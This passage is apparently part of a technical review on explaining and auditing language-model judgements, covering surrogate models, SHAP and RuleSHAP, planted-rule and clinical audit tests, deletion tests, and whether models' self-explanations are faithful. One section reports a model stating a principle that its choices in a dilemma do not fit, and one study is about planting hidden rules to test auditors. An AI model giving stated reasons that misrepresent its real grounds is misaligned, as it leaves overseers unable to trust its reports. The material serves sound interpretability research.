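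The last condition is called disconnected because it skips ratings 2 and 4, so no single threshold can describe it. One instruction can affect several of the seven numbers. For example, a one-sentence explanation is short and should also score low for overload and high for oversimplification. Counting each affected number separately gives 14 planted rules per model.

### From tree paths to rules

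A bar chart of SHAP values might show that commonality and positivity both affect the length of an explanation, but not that uncommon topics get long explanations only if they are also fairly positive. Some researchers prefer rules to attributions because a rule can express this condition directly.

RuleFit, a method from 2008, extracts rules from a tree ensemble. It first trains gradient-boosted trees and turns their paths into rules such as "commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3". Each rule then becomes a column in a new table, with a 1 for every topic that satisfies it and a 0 for the rest. Finally, a lasso regression predicts the output from these columns by minimising

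$$\tfrac12\,\lVert \mathbf{v} - X\mathbf{w} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here **v** holds the outputs, X is the table of rules, and wⱼ is the weight on rule j. The second term penalises every nonzero weight, so the regression drops most rules. The remaining rules make up the explanation.

Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, uses SHAP values to steer this process:

1. It computes SHAP values for every topic. A feature's overall importance is the mean of its absolute values plus their standard deviation, which favours features with rare but strong effects. The importances are then rescaled to add up to 1.
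2. It trains 300 trees, each up to five levels deep. At each level, the algorithm can choose from only about one randomly drawn feature, and important features have a higher chance of being drawn.
3. It changes the lasso's charge for each rule, dividing it by the average importance of the features in that rule. A rule with an average importance of 0.3 costs a tenth as much as one with 0.03.
4. It ranks the surviving rules by the size of their effect.

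Suppose two of the eleven features matter. If every feature is equally likely to be drawn, a path with five tests includes at least one of the two with probability 1 − (9/11)⁵, or about 0.63. If features are drawn in proportion to their SHAP importance and these two have 60% of the total, the probability rises to 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 0.99. But if SHAP gives high importance to the wrong features, the error carries over into the later steps.

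To compute these SHAP values, Sovrano needed outputs for mixtures of two sets of ratings. Often no topic had exactly the mixture needed, so the program used the output for the real topic with the most similar ratings. In effect, this is a surrogate that predicts from the nearest example. Sovrano didn't use TreeSHAP, which might have done better or worse when applied to a tree ensemble.

### Mean reciprocal rank

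Sovrano scored the methods by how high they ranked the planted rules. A planted rule scores 1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/4 if it comes fourth, and 0 if it doesn't appear. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. For example, if a method ranks one of three planted rules first, ranks another fourth, and leaves out the other, its mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

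The measure usually has a cut-off, k, below which a rule counts as missing. If B is the number of planted rules and rⱼ the rank of rule j, then

$$\mathrm{MRR@}k = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j:\, r_j \le k} \frac{1}{r_j}$$

With a cut-off of three, the rule in fourth place no longer counts and the example scores 0.33. With a cut-off of one, the score is the share of planted rules that came first.

An extracted rule counted as a match only if it had the right output, the right features and equivalent thresholds. SHAP produces no rules, so its score measures only whether it ranked the right features first. A random ordering of eleven features would put any given feature first 9% of the time.

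### What the methods recovered

With a cut-off of one, global SHAP scored 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model. RuleFit averaged 0.31 across the five models and RuleSHAP 0.57. The scores by type of behaviour were:

| Method | Single threshold | Conjunction | Disconnected rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP (features only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

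Single decision trees scored 0 on every model. A path through a large tree usually tests several features, so a planted condition tends to appear with extra conditions attached and then doesn't count as an exact match. A tree can therefore score 0 even if it predicts well.

RuleSHAP's advantage came mostly from its second step, the weighted draws. Removing them lowered its score on the smaller Llama from 0.50 to 0.07. Removing the adjusted lasso instead lowered the score to 0.28 on the smaller Llama and made no difference on the larger one.

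RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, about 12% fewer than RuleFit in total. Nobody would read that many, so an auditor would depend on the top of the list. But for 43% of the planted rules, RuleSHAP failed to put the rule first.

Some of the explanation method's apparent failures may have occurred because the model didn't follow the instruction. SHAP's scores for the single threshold are consistent with one test per model, in which it ranked commonality first for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, second for GPT-3.5 Turbo, fourth for the larger Llama and seventh for the smaller one. But the smaller Llama hardly seems to have followed the instruction. Its distance correlation between commonality and length, which also detects curved relationships, was only 0.15. If commonality barely affected the length, a low rank was correct. The larger Llama's correlation was at least 0.32, so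 its fourth-place ranking looks more like a real error by SHAP.

The scoring also penalises rules that are true but weren't planted. GPT-4o tended to write more about common topics even without extra instruction. When Sovrano planted the disconnected rule in GPT-4o, one of RuleSHAP's leading rules for length applied only to topics with an interdisciplinarity rating of 3. The instruction planted for those topics was about convoluted language, but convoluted explanations may well be longer.

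Scores from the model acting as a judge, the outputs closest to the judgements that concern a moral auditor, were the hardest to explain. Sovrano reports results with and without them, and the difference gives these counts of planted rules ranked first across the five models:

| Method | Measured properties | Judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 17 of 30 | 5 of 40 |
| RuleSHAP | 22 of 30 | 18 of 40 |

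One reason may be that the instruction affected the judge's score only indirectly, by changing the explanation that the judge then read.

When the methods missed a planted rule, they usually extracted one with the right output or direction but at least one wrong feature or threshold. Such a rule can still predict much of a model's behaviour while misstating the condition behind it. Sovrano reports that RuleSHAP's leading rules also reproduced the planted behaviour more closely than those of the other rule-extraction methods.

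### The right features were always on the list

The program that sent the instructions used the same ratings that the explanation methods received. The planted cause therefore had to be among the eleven columns, with no measurement error. If GPT-4o wrongly rated a familiar topic as uncommon, the program acted on that wrong rating. The five-point scale also left only four places for a threshold.

A researcher explaining moral scores has none of these advantages. If a language model rated first-person stories 2 points higher and the table had no column for the narrator, a surrogate would attribute the difference to listed features that are more common in those stories, such as apologies. Sovrano's test can't show how often this happens because its table always includes the true cause.

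*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) studied a harder problem, in which the user of an explanation doesn't know what misleading signal to look for. It agreed with earlier evidence that attribution methods are ineffective at revealing signals people can't see in the input. The paper predates the current use of language models as judges, but the same difficulty applies to any cause that nobody thought to code as a feature.

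Another objection to Sovrano's design is that the condition was in a separate program, so the language model never had to apply it. Two other studies planted the cause by training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary people, each of whom weighed five attributes of an item such as a flat or a refrigerator. The weights were random, so common sense was no help in guessing them. The models then made new choices on each person's behalf, and logistic regressions fitted to those choices gave weights that correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 and 0.87. A simple surrogate can therefore recover much of a trained preference. The correlations don't show whether the remaining error came from the regressions or from the models' imperfect learning.

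Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 copies of a small language model to follow hidden decision trees. Every input listed ten named fields, and the tree used between one and four of them. One of the methods they tested was given only ten of a model's decisions. It searched for decision trees that fitted all ten and took a majority vote among them. It identified the relevant fields with an F1 score of 93% when the hidden tree used one field, but only 45% when it used four. Ten decisions are far fewer than 4,000 ratings, and the methods improved when given more. But the task was easier in other ways, because the true rule was itself a tree and the input listed its fields by name.

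None of these tests planted the cause of a moral rating. A more demanding test would train a model to rate first-person stories 2 points higher, then give the stories and ratings to researchers who didn't know this and had to choose the features themselves. It would also need models with no planted cause, to show how often the researchers reported one anyway. Even a rule that passed such a test would describe only the model's behaviour. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) therefore uses RuleSHAP's rules as a starting point and tests them by disabling individual neurons.

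### Planted flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran a blinded audit, in which the auditor didn't know which models had been altered. The auditor was a language model, GPT-6 Astra, and the targets were models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical variables. Eight targets were unaltered. Another 24 had one flaw each: the predicted risk was too low for a subgroup of patients, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk, or the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a certain age.

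GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It saw no patient records and could only make up inputs and read the model's predictions for them. In each audit, it wrote a surrogate formula and, separately, a list of problems. The formulas reproduced the models' predictions with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for the researchers' fitted benchmark. The lists included the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on one logistic regression, in which the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of its kind.

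The study doesn't show that the faithful surrogates revealed the flaws, because the auditor could find a flaw by querying the model directly, and nobody tested whether a reader could find it from the formula alone. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, which made them hard to read. They could contain only straight lines, bends and products of two variables, so they couldn't exactly represent a subgroup defined by three conditions.

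A formula could also miss a flaw completely and still have a high R², as with the surrogate that failed on stories involving consent. The log-odds were 1 too low for the smallest planted subgroup, which contained about 6% of patients. If the predictions have a variance of 2, leaving this flaw out of the formula would lower R² by only about 0.03.

The lists also contained many false or trivial alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, often a minor step of the kind tree-based models always contain. About 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The auditor listed an average of 17 problems for unaltered models and 10 for flawed ones. But in 68 of the 69 audits where it found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first.

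A script without a language model found all 24 flaws. The people who wrote it knew which three kinds to look for, but GPT-6 Astra's instructions named the same three. The study therefore does not show how well either would detect an unexpected flaw. Clinical models are also easier to audit than moral judgements in one respect, because an auditor can change only a patient's age, whereas changing one fact in a story usually means rewriting some of its sentences.

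### Rules checked against a judge's verdicts

Even when no cause was planted, researchers can check whether rules predict a model's verdicts. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* for Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, two language models that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. Their method needs no list of features. One part, CLoVE, explains single verdicts, and the other, GloVE, explains the judge's overall policy.

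CLoVE explains a verdict by listing considerations on both sides. In one example, a prompt asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, and the judge wrongly called it harmful. The explanation was that the prompt was harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". To produce such explanations, a second language model proposes concepts in favour of each possible verdict. LIME then finds the words that most affected the judge's actual output, here "cut off" on one side and "fish" and "cooking" on the other. A further language model call discards any concept that those words don't support.

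GloVE merges these explanations into general rules. It groups similar concepts, has a language model propose labels for each group, and uses a separate fact-checking program to choose the label that covers the most concepts. After several rounds, it produces rules of the form "harmful if the prompt mentions X, despite Y".

The rules agreed with the judges on 57% to 98% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data set. The highest figures are less impressive because some data sets, such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are collections of harmful requests. A rule that always answered "harmful" might do nearly as well on them, and the paper doesn't report that baseline. On the four data sets with a more even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, agreement ranged from 57% to 84%. GELPE, an older method that builds a decision tree from important words, agreed with Granite Guardian less often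 than the rules did on six of the seven data sets and tied on the other. It agreed with Llama Guard more often than the rules did on five of the seven.

The checks are also weaker than the word "verifiable" in the title suggests. CLoVE confirms that a concept fits the influential words, but it doesn't remove the concept from the prompt to see whether the verdict changes. "Culinary context" may fit the words "fish" and "cooking" even if the judge responded to something else about them, such as how often they appear in harmless prompts. Planting a rule in the judge, for example that anything set in a video game is harmless, would show whether GloVE could recover it.

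Gajcin and colleagues also asked 18 of their co-workers to predict a judge's verdicts on ten prompts after reading either GloVE's rules or GELPE's. Those who read GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those who read GELPE's were right 58% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No participants made predictions without reading rules, so the study can't show whether either set improved their predictions.

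## Checks that change the prompt or ask the model for its reasons

A researcher who doubts a surrogate's attributions can test the target model directly, either by changing a prompt and seeing how the score changes or by asking the model why it gave the score. Neither check depends on how well the surrogate fits.

### Shapley values without a surrogate

The target model itself can supply the values v(S) in Shapley's formula. To explain why the car story got a 9, a researcher divides the story into parts, such as sentences or facts, and asks the model to rate every subset of them.

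The main obstacle to direct attribution is the number of model calls it takes. A prompt with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets, so a story with 10 parts has 1,024 versions to score. Explaining 4,000 such stories would take about 4.1 million calls, compared with the 4,000 to 40,000 needed to train a surrogate. Direct attribution takes fewer calls only when there are few judgements to explain. For example, if one pupil disputes the grade on a 10-part essay, direct attribution takes 1,024 calls, while training a surrogate would mean scoring thousands of essays.

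Removing parts can also produce odd prompts. An apology makes little sense without the injuries, and removing every part leaves the model with an empty story to rate. Replacing a part often works better. If "he knew the brakes were bad" becomes "he believed the brakes were sound", the values describe the difference between two complete stories.

A further problem is that the formula treats v(S) as a fixed number, while a language model's ratings of the same text can vary. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out which of the Shapley properties survive this randomness. They compared four procedures:

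| Procedure | Calls for ten parts | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subsets, new answer each time | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| All subsets, stored answers | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of three parts | 36 | no | no | yes |
| Removing one part at a time | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The last two counts assume that the researcher stores and reuses the model's answers. Each subset enters the calculation several times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus. If the researcher asks the model again each time, and it rates the same version 6 once and 7 later, the two terms don't cancel. Efficiency then fails, meaning that the contributions no longer add up to the difference between the ratings of the full story and the empty one. Storing the first answer solves this and cuts the number of calls by a factor of ten.

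The two procedures that take little compute can give the wrong credit to parts that work together. The sliding window varies three neighbouring parts at a time and keeps the rest of the prompt. Removing one part at a time gives each of two facts full credit when they matter only in combination, so their total is twice the real effect. But if two sentences both reveal that the seller knew about the brakes, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. Shapley values would split the credit equally in both cases.

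The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are weaker than they look, because they apply only to the answers that the model happened to give. A sentence with no influence is certain to get zero only if the model's answers with and without it are identical, which is unlikely when answers are random. Suppose the answers vary with a standard deviation of 1 point and the researcher stores one answer for each of the 1,024 versions. The value of an irrelevant sentence then has a standard deviation of

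$$\sqrt{2\sum_{s=0}^{9}\frac{1}{100\binom{9}{s}}} \approx 0.22$$

points. Four prompts cause 86% of this variance: the full story, the story without the sentence, the sentence alone and the empty story. For all ten parts together there are 22 such prompts. Averaging ten answers for each of them would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.10, at a cost of 198 extra calls.

Naudot and colleagues tried the procedures on GPT-4.1 mini with prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. They defined v(S) as the similarity between the answer to a partial list and the answer to the full list. The values from stored answers stayed close to those from new answers, while removing one symptom at a time gave less stable results. The values from new answers were the standard for comparison, but they are noisy too, so a small departure from them isn't necessarily an error.

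### Prompt regressions and cheaper models

The arithmetic experiment by Lauziere and colleagues falls between direct attribution and an ordinary surrogate. It tested every allowed combination of prompt components, as exact Shapley values require, but the researchers summarised the results with a regression. Half of the ten worked examples were wrong. The score was the probability of the answer "5" divided by its probability when the prompt contained only the question.

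A regression without interactions had an adjusted R² of 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. Wrong examples such as "2+2=3" lowered both models' scores. Instructions had less predictable effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" raised Mistral-7B's score slightly but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 3.1, about as much as "Ignore what I say next" did.

The coefficients had correlations of 0.969 and 0.997 with Shapley values for the same components, which Lauziere and colleagues regard as validating the regression. But both measures average a component's effect across the same prompts, with different weights, so they can agree closely while both hiding large interactions. For example, the bare question has a score of 1 by definition, but the regression for GPT-OSS-20B predicts 3.3. In regressions that included interactions between the examples, adjusted R² was 0.78 to 0.86, and a second wrong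 example usually did less damage than the first.

Another way to save money is to compute attributions on a cheaper language model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used LIME and a sampling version of SHAP with 1,000 altered inputs per explanation. They estimated that 50 such explanations of GPT-4o would cost more than $100, so they explained small models such as Qwen 2.5 instead. Before using a small model for a task, they tested on a sample whether its explanations predicted the expensive model's outputs at least 90% as well as explanations computed on the expensive model itself. If they did, the small model was used only for inputs on which both models gave the same answer.

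This cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by up to 88%. The best evidence that the explanations were useful comes from a test on GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to its prompts until its accuracy at classifying sentiment fell below 80%, then removed the examples that the explanations marked as harmful. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with the small model's explanations and 94.2% with explanations computed directly on GPT-4o, compared with 87.1% after random deletions. The method may work less well for moral judgements, since two models can give the same verdict for different reasons. The small model is also a kind of surrogate, so a gap between surrogate and target remains.

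### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of an input that an explanation calls important and measures how much the target's score changes. If the explanation is right, the score should change more than it does after random deletions.

*From Scoring to Explanations* applied this test to transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, divided into about 6,000 segments of 15 minutes. Experts had rated the teacher's feedback in each segment from 1 to 7. Eight small language models trained on these ratings and nine chat models scored 1,230 held-out segments. For the small models, the researchers computed a SHAP value for every sentence. They asked each chat model to list the ten sentences that mattered most. The paper calls these lists rationales, although they contain no written reasons. The researchers then deleted each model's top ten sentences one at a time and had the same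 model rescore the remaining text after each deletion.

Deleting sentences barely changed the scores. The average change per deleted sentence was 0.005 to 0.033 points for the small models and 0.003 to 0.039 for the chat models. The largest average change, about 0.4 points after ten deletions, came from a chat model's own list (Qwen3 235B), not from SHAP. Random deletions, which the researchers tried on six of the models, changed the scores by less than 0.01 points per sentence.

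The paper concludes that SHAP is more faithful than the lists, but the averages don't show this. Across all the models, the mean change per sentence was 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the lists. The comparison also involves different models, whose scores have very different spreads. Ten deletions moved the large DeBERTa model's scores by 0.05 points, about 30% of their standard deviation, and Mistral Small's by 0.03 points, only about 4% of theirs. DeBERTa's scores varied so little that there was little to explain, and none of the small models had a lower average error than a constant guess.

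The averages may also understate the influence of single sentences. They keep the sign of each change, so the drop from deleting a sentence that had raised the score can cancel out the rise from deleting one that had lowered it. Repetition has a similar effect, because if a teacher asks good questions throughout the lesson, removing ten of them still leaves plenty of evidence of good feedback.

Exchanging the explanations between models gives a better comparison. Deleting the chat models' sentences moved the small models' scores much less than deleting the SHAP sentences did. This was partly to be expected, because the SHAP values came from the small models. The reverse test gives SHAP no such advantage. Deleting the sentence with the highest SHAP value in a small model often made a chat model's score jump immediately, though further deletions added little. Some of the sentences SHAP identified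 therefore affected other models' scores too. Yet the SHAP sentences and the chat models' lists shared only one or two sentences in ten on average.

Deletion also damages the conversation, for example by leaving a pupil's answer without its question, so a score may change because the text no longer makes sense. Random deletions only partly control for this, because removing an important question may disrupt the conversation more than removing a random sentence of the same length.

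### Comparing stated reasons with attributions

A self-explanation is a language model's stated reasons for its own judgement. One way to test it is to compare it with attributions computed on the same model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which estimated the probability that a borrower would repay a loan. Each prompt listed 21 facts about the loan and the borrower. The inputs were already rows of features, so the researchers could compute SHAP values directly on the language models.

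They approximated the values by adding the features in four random orders against five background cases, which took about 440 calls per loan, or 110,000 per model for 250 loans. They separately asked each model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all.

For the two features that the paper examines in detail, the stated directions mostly matched the SHAP values. The exception was Gemma's stated direction for the debt-to-income ratio, which was negative. Its SHAP values for high ratios were positive, meaning that high ratios raised the predicted chance of repayment. This could be a false self-explanation, but four orders give only a rough estimate of each SHAP value. Gemma also gave the direction without being shown a particular loan, so its answer may have described the effect of debt in general rather than the effect on its own estimates.

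AlMarri and colleagues also trained LightGBM on real repayment records and compared its SHAP values with those of the language models. A higher interest rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment but lowered all three language models' predictions. This difference isn't evidence against the self-explanations, because LightGBM learned to predict repayment, not the language models' answers. It also may not show that high rates help borrowers repay. Interest rates tend to follow a loan's risk grade, so LightGBM may have used the rate to correct for the grade, much as the earlier surrogate used a story's length to correct its count of words about deceit.

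Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, built a surrogate from the self-explanations themselves. Their method asks a language model to classify a text, state a probability, and list the factors behind its decision with a weight for each. It combines similar factors until five remain. It then changes the weights slightly at random, sends them back with the same text, and asks for a new probability. After many repetitions, a linear regression predicts the probabilities from the weights. The average R² values were:

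| Model | Film reviews | Harmless prompts that look harmful | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The regressions therefore left most of the variance unexplained, and part of the R² may be due to chance. With 50 answers per text, for example, five factors with no real effect would reach an average R² of about 0.10 on the data used to fit them. But R² can also be low simply because the model is very confident and small changes hardly affect its probability.

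A more important limitation is that the method changes the stated weights but not the text. A model could respond sensibly to new weights even if the factors had not affected its original verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore present LAMP as a test of consistency, not of whether the stated reasons are the true ones.

In another test, a language model rewrote the texts to reflect different weights, and the surrogates predicted the new probabilities with small errors. But the surrogates based these predictions on weights that the target model had reported for the rewritten texts, so the test still relates one part of the model's answer to another.

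### Predicting behaviour from self-explanations

A useful explanation of one judgement should help people predict similar judgements. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* to test the self-explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, explained its answer, and then answered a question about a similar case. Five other language models tried to predict the second answer from the two questions and the model's first answer, without the explanation and then with it.

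There were 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven data sets. In six of them, which covered health, employment, income and banking, the cases came from real records and differed in at most two features. The seventh contained dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

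$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalised gain of 35%. All 18 models had a positive overall gain, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. Explanations written for the user helped more than the models' much longer reasoning traces, at least for the Qwen 3 models on which the researchers compared them.

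A gain of 100% was impossible because the models' answers varied. Mayne and colleagues used repeated answers to estimate the highest possible gain, which was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models had gains of about 35%, so this variation doesn't explain most of the shortfall from 100%.

An explanation could help even if it revealed nothing about the model that wrote it. It might simply remind the predictor how people usually reason about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three strongest models in each family:

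| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than another model's. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. However, explanations from a different model that had reached the same answer produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on such knowledge.

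The explanations also reduced a bias in the predictors, which too often predicted that the second answer would differ from the first. When the two answers were the same, the predictors forecast a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the two predictors that were most accurate without them, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

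In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include cases that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. In the income data, changes in education or occupation were more likely to produce such errors than changes in race, sex or age. This gives little support to the idea that the models were mainly concealing social bias.

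The results were weakest on the Moral Machine dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes. Explanations from every Gemma 3 model and from the two smallest Qwen 3 models made the predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. A model's own explanation was only 0.9 percentage points better than another model's. The favourable overall result is therefore weak evidence about models' explanations of their own moral verdicts.

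One dilemma shows how such an explanation can mislead. The car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, which fits a preference based on sex better than the principle it stated. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. But each model answered each version only once, so ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

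### When the methods disagree

Suppose the surrogate assigns −0.5 points to the apology in the car story, deleting the apology leaves the score at 9, and the model lists the seller's remorse among its reasons. These findings can all be consistent. The surrogate compares the story with an average background, whereas the deletion test compares it with the same story minus one sentence. The model may have stated a general principle that made no difference in this case.

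Each method could also be wrong. The effect that the surrogate attributes to the apology may come from something that often accompanies apologies, such as milder injuries. Deleting the apology may have left in a later sentence in which a victim accepts it. The self-explanation may just be a reason that people commonly give for such verdicts. Accepting the answer that most of the methods give is unsafe, because a surrogate and a self-explanation can both identify a plausible feature that the target model did not use.

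The disagreement does suggest what to test next. The surrogate and the self-explanation can each be turned into a prediction about an edited prompt, and the target's score shows which prediction was closer. The worked surrogate, for example, predicts that consent lowers a story's wrongness by 3 points when there is serious harm and makes no difference otherwise. A researcher could test this in four steps:

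1. Write new stories, with plots that the surrogate never saw, in pairs that differ only in whether the victim consented. Half of the pairs should involve serious harm.
2. Ask people who don't know the scores to confirm that nothing else relevant changed. Removing consent may, for instance, make the act seem more malicious.
3. Add a third version of each story with an edit of similar length to an irrelevant detail, to measure the effect of rewording alone.
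4. Score all the versions with the target model and compare the differences with the surrogate's predictions for the same rows.

The comparison should use the surrogate's two predictions, not the SHAP value of consent, which depends on the background data. If the scores fall by about 3 points in the harmful stories and stay the same in the others, the claim holds for stories of this kind. If they fall by 1 point in both groups, the surrogate gives the wrong effect size and includes an interaction that the language model doesn't show.

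For a fixed number of calls, scoring more stories is better than scoring the same stories repeatedly. Suppose single scores have a noise variance of 1 and the true effect of consent varies between stories with a variance of 1. With 200 pairs and one score per version, the average difference has a standard error of √(3/200), or 0.12 points. With 50 pairs and four scores per version, the same number of calls gives a standard error of √(1.5/50), or 0.17 points. A claim about one particular story, such as the driverless-car dilemma, still requires repeated answers to that story.

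### What the scores leave out

Editing the prompt cannot reveal information that the target model encodes but that does not affect its score. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B while the models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

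The researchers recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it gave a score. They used a sparse autoencoder to separate these into components, and kept the few dozen that were active more often for summaries that experts had rated well, or more often for those they had rated badly. They trained a simple regression, called a probe, to predict the experts' ratings from these components. They measured agreement with the experts by Krippendorff's alpha on 320 summaries held out from training.

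The probes agreed with the experts more closely than the models' own scores did in seven of eight comparisons, although the margin was small for relevance. The exception was Gemma's rating of consistency. The largest difference was in fluency, where Gemma's scores had an alpha of −0.42, worse than chance, and its probe had 0.56. For Qwen, the figures were −0.11 and 0.60.

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on expert ratings, which the models had not been given. When Haldar and colleagues trained a similar regression on the models' score outputs, agreement improved but stayed below the probes' level. Summaries of the same article or from the same summarising program could also appear in both the training and test sets, so the probes may have learned some clues other than quality.

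A surrogate of Gemma's fluency scores would miss information in the model's activations, but editing the prompt might show why the scores were poor. The instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so a researcher could add the missing capitals and have Gemma score the summaries again. A large rise in the scores would show that capitalisation had affected them, but not what other information about fluency the activations contained.

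The probes show that information about quality is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it when it produces a score. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to alter the components of the activations that carry this information while the model is running and see whether the score changes.
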